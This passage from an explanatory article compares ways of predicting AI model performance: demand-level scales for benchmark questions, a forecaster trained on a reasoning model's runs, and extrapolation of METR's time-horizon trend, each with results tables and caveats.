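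The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's *ability* on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate ability on one scale, they used only questions that were no more demanding on any other scale than on that one, so that a failure on a logic question, for example, would not simply reflect missing knowledge of chemistry.

The peer-reviewed version, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), compares one model's abilities with the demands of four benchmarks that supposedly all test reasoning. The model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, scores 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands only 2, 1 and 0 on the same scales, and the model got 90.5 per cent of the questions right.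 The harder half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, demands about 4 or 5 on some scales, and the model scored 13.3 per cent. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH problems, yet the model did slightly worse on it (59.1 against 61.8 per cent). The researchers attribute this to the scientific knowledge that GPQA also requires.

A benchmark can fail to measure what its name suggests. One set of civil service examination questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but by the researchers' criteria, its questions vary enough to measure knowledge of applied and social sciences, not logical reasoning. A prediction about a purely logical task based on its score could easily be wrong.

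Their main test of prediction did not compare abilities with demands directly. For each language model, they trained a random forest, Breiman's method, to predict from the 19 numbers whether the model would answer a question correctly. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question. One was a random forest given a numerical summary of the words. The other was a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned for the purpose. For the tests on new material, they left whole tasks or whole benchmarks out of the training data. The scores again show how well each predictor ranks successes above failures, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the accurate ones:

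| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The demand levels also gave more accurate probabilities. On new benchmarks, the predicted chance of success differed from the actual success rate by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training a forest on the demand levels took four seconds, while fine-tuning the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

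The advantage was much smaller for the most capable system in the study, OpenAI's o1. On new benchmarks, predictions of its performance from demand levels scored 0.71, compared with 0.70 for the fine-tuned model. On familiar tasks, the predictions from demand levels had scored 0.85. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard questions and to missing combinations of demands in their data. They expect wider coverage to bring scores on new benchmarks up to those on familiar ones, but have not shown this. All 15 models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and the shortage of hard questions is a bigger problem for the much stronger models released since.

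Predicting from demand levels assumes that two questions with the same 19 numbers are about equally hard for a given model. This is a form of sparsity, and the researchers found that as few as six of the scales predicted almost as well as all 19. A low ability in logic can explain why a model fails logic questions across many benchmarks, much as poor eyesight explains why someone misreads signs. The explanation is only partial, because the ability level summarises the model's own results and doesn't show how the network reasons. It also covers only right and wrong answers. The researchers suggest adding scales for safety, which would have to predict what a system tends to do as well as what it can do.

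### Training a forecaster on behaviour

The other approach predicts behaviour without explaining it. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Earlier research found that these steps often omit things that influenced the answer, so reading them is not a reliable way to predict what the model will do. Levy et al. therefore trained a second network to forecast the model's behaviour from the question, steps and answer of a single run.

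The forecaster started as a copy of the model with a new output layer. It was trained to predict how likely the model is to give the same answer if run again, and how much removing each part of the question would change the answer. The training data came from running the model ten times on each question and, for the second task, another ten times on each shortened version. The questions came from three datasets: factual claims to check against Wikipedia, logic puzzles and mathematical word problems.

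For comparison, they gave the same runs to two much larger language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked for the same forecasts. The results below are for Qwen3.5-2B, a small reasoning model tested on the Wikipedia claims and the logic puzzles. Each number is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put all the cases in the right order and about 0 if the order is random.

| | Effect of removing parts | Chance of the same answer |
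|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computing power. As Breiman would have expected, a developer can therefore learn to predict some of a model's behaviour even if no one understands the model or its written steps.

The results on new data are weaker. They come from another reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The last two columns give the correlations after the researchers had trained the forecaster further on examples from the new dataset:

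| Data | Removing parts | Same answer | Removing parts, after further training | Same answer, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.72 | 0.57 | | |
| New kind of Wikipedia claim | 0.57 | 0.31 | | |
| New dataset: Wikipedia claims | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| New dataset: logic puzzles | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| New dataset: word problems | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.19 |

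The forecaster still did better than both larger models on the new kind of Wikipedia claim, which involved numbers. But on an entirely new dataset it could barely forecast whether the model would repeat its answer, and for logic puzzles it did no better than chance. Further training helped, but it required running the model many times on the new questions, so the dataset was no longer new. Levy and colleagues say they have not established how well their method works on substantially different tasks.

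Taking away the written steps substantially hurt only one of the two kinds of forecast, though they claim it hurt both. The correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.32 for forecasts of repeated answers, but only from 0.72 to 0.71 for forecasts of the effect of removing parts of the question. For the second kind, nearly all the useful information was therefore already in the question and the answer.

The scores in the two studies are not comparable because they measure different things. Zhou and colleagues predict the result before the model sees the question. Levy and colleagues need one run on the same question, so they forecast behaviour under conditions very close to ones they have observed. Zhou and colleagues' results provide the fairest comparison of the two approaches, since their fine-tuned language model was also a forecaster trained directly on behaviour. It predicted as well as the demand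 levels did on familiar tasks, but fell behind on new tasks and further behind on new benchmarks.

A likely reason is that a demand level, such as a 4 for logical reasoning, means the same thing in a law examination as in a mathematics problem, while a network trained on the text may rely on wording or layout specific to one benchmark. People built this consistency into the scales when they decided what makes questions hard. A forecaster trained on enough different benchmarks might learn something similar by itself, but neither study tested that.

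### Extrapolating a trend in test results

Developers and governments also want to predict systems that do not exist yet. They usually plot past test results against time and extend the line. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. It measures length by the time the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reported in January that time horizons had been growing exponentially, with a doubling time that depends on when the data start.

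If the horizon doubles every $T$ days, it grows by a factor of $2^{365/T}$ in a year. The table applies this to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes, and gives the horizons it implies for the best models one and two years later:

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 70 hours |
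| From 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 37 hours | 254 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours | 1,570 hours |

The three forecasts use the same measurements and the same kind of curve, but after two years the highest is 22 times the lowest. At 40 working hours a week, the lowest is a task that takes less than two weeks, and the highest is one that takes about nine months.

The measurements do not show which starting year is right, so a forecaster has to choose one based on what she thinks drives the growth. Using all the data gives her more models to work with, but assumes that progress in 2019 had the same causes as progress in 2025. Starting in 2024 avoids that assumption, but leaves her with fewer models, and she may mistake a brief spurt for a lasting trend. If she thinks a new training method sped up progress in 2024 and still has room to improve, she has a reason to use the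 recent data. If she thinks developers have already got most of the gains from that method, she should expect slower growth than the recent data suggest. An exponential curve also has no limits, so extending it would miss a slowdown caused by a shortage of chips or electricity.

METR has since updated its figures. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent reduction equals about a month of growth at the fastest of the three rates, so the correction matters much less than the choice of starting year. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in March, about four months after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The model's horizon was at least 16 hours. At the three rates in the table, the horizon would have grown from 320 minutes to roughly 8, 10 and 14 hours over those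 four months.

The new result is higher than all three, so it is stronger evidence against the slowest rate than against the other two. But it comes from a single model, and METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Most of the forecasts in the table exceed that limit. To check them, METR will need longer tasks and must also know how long each one takes a skilled person.
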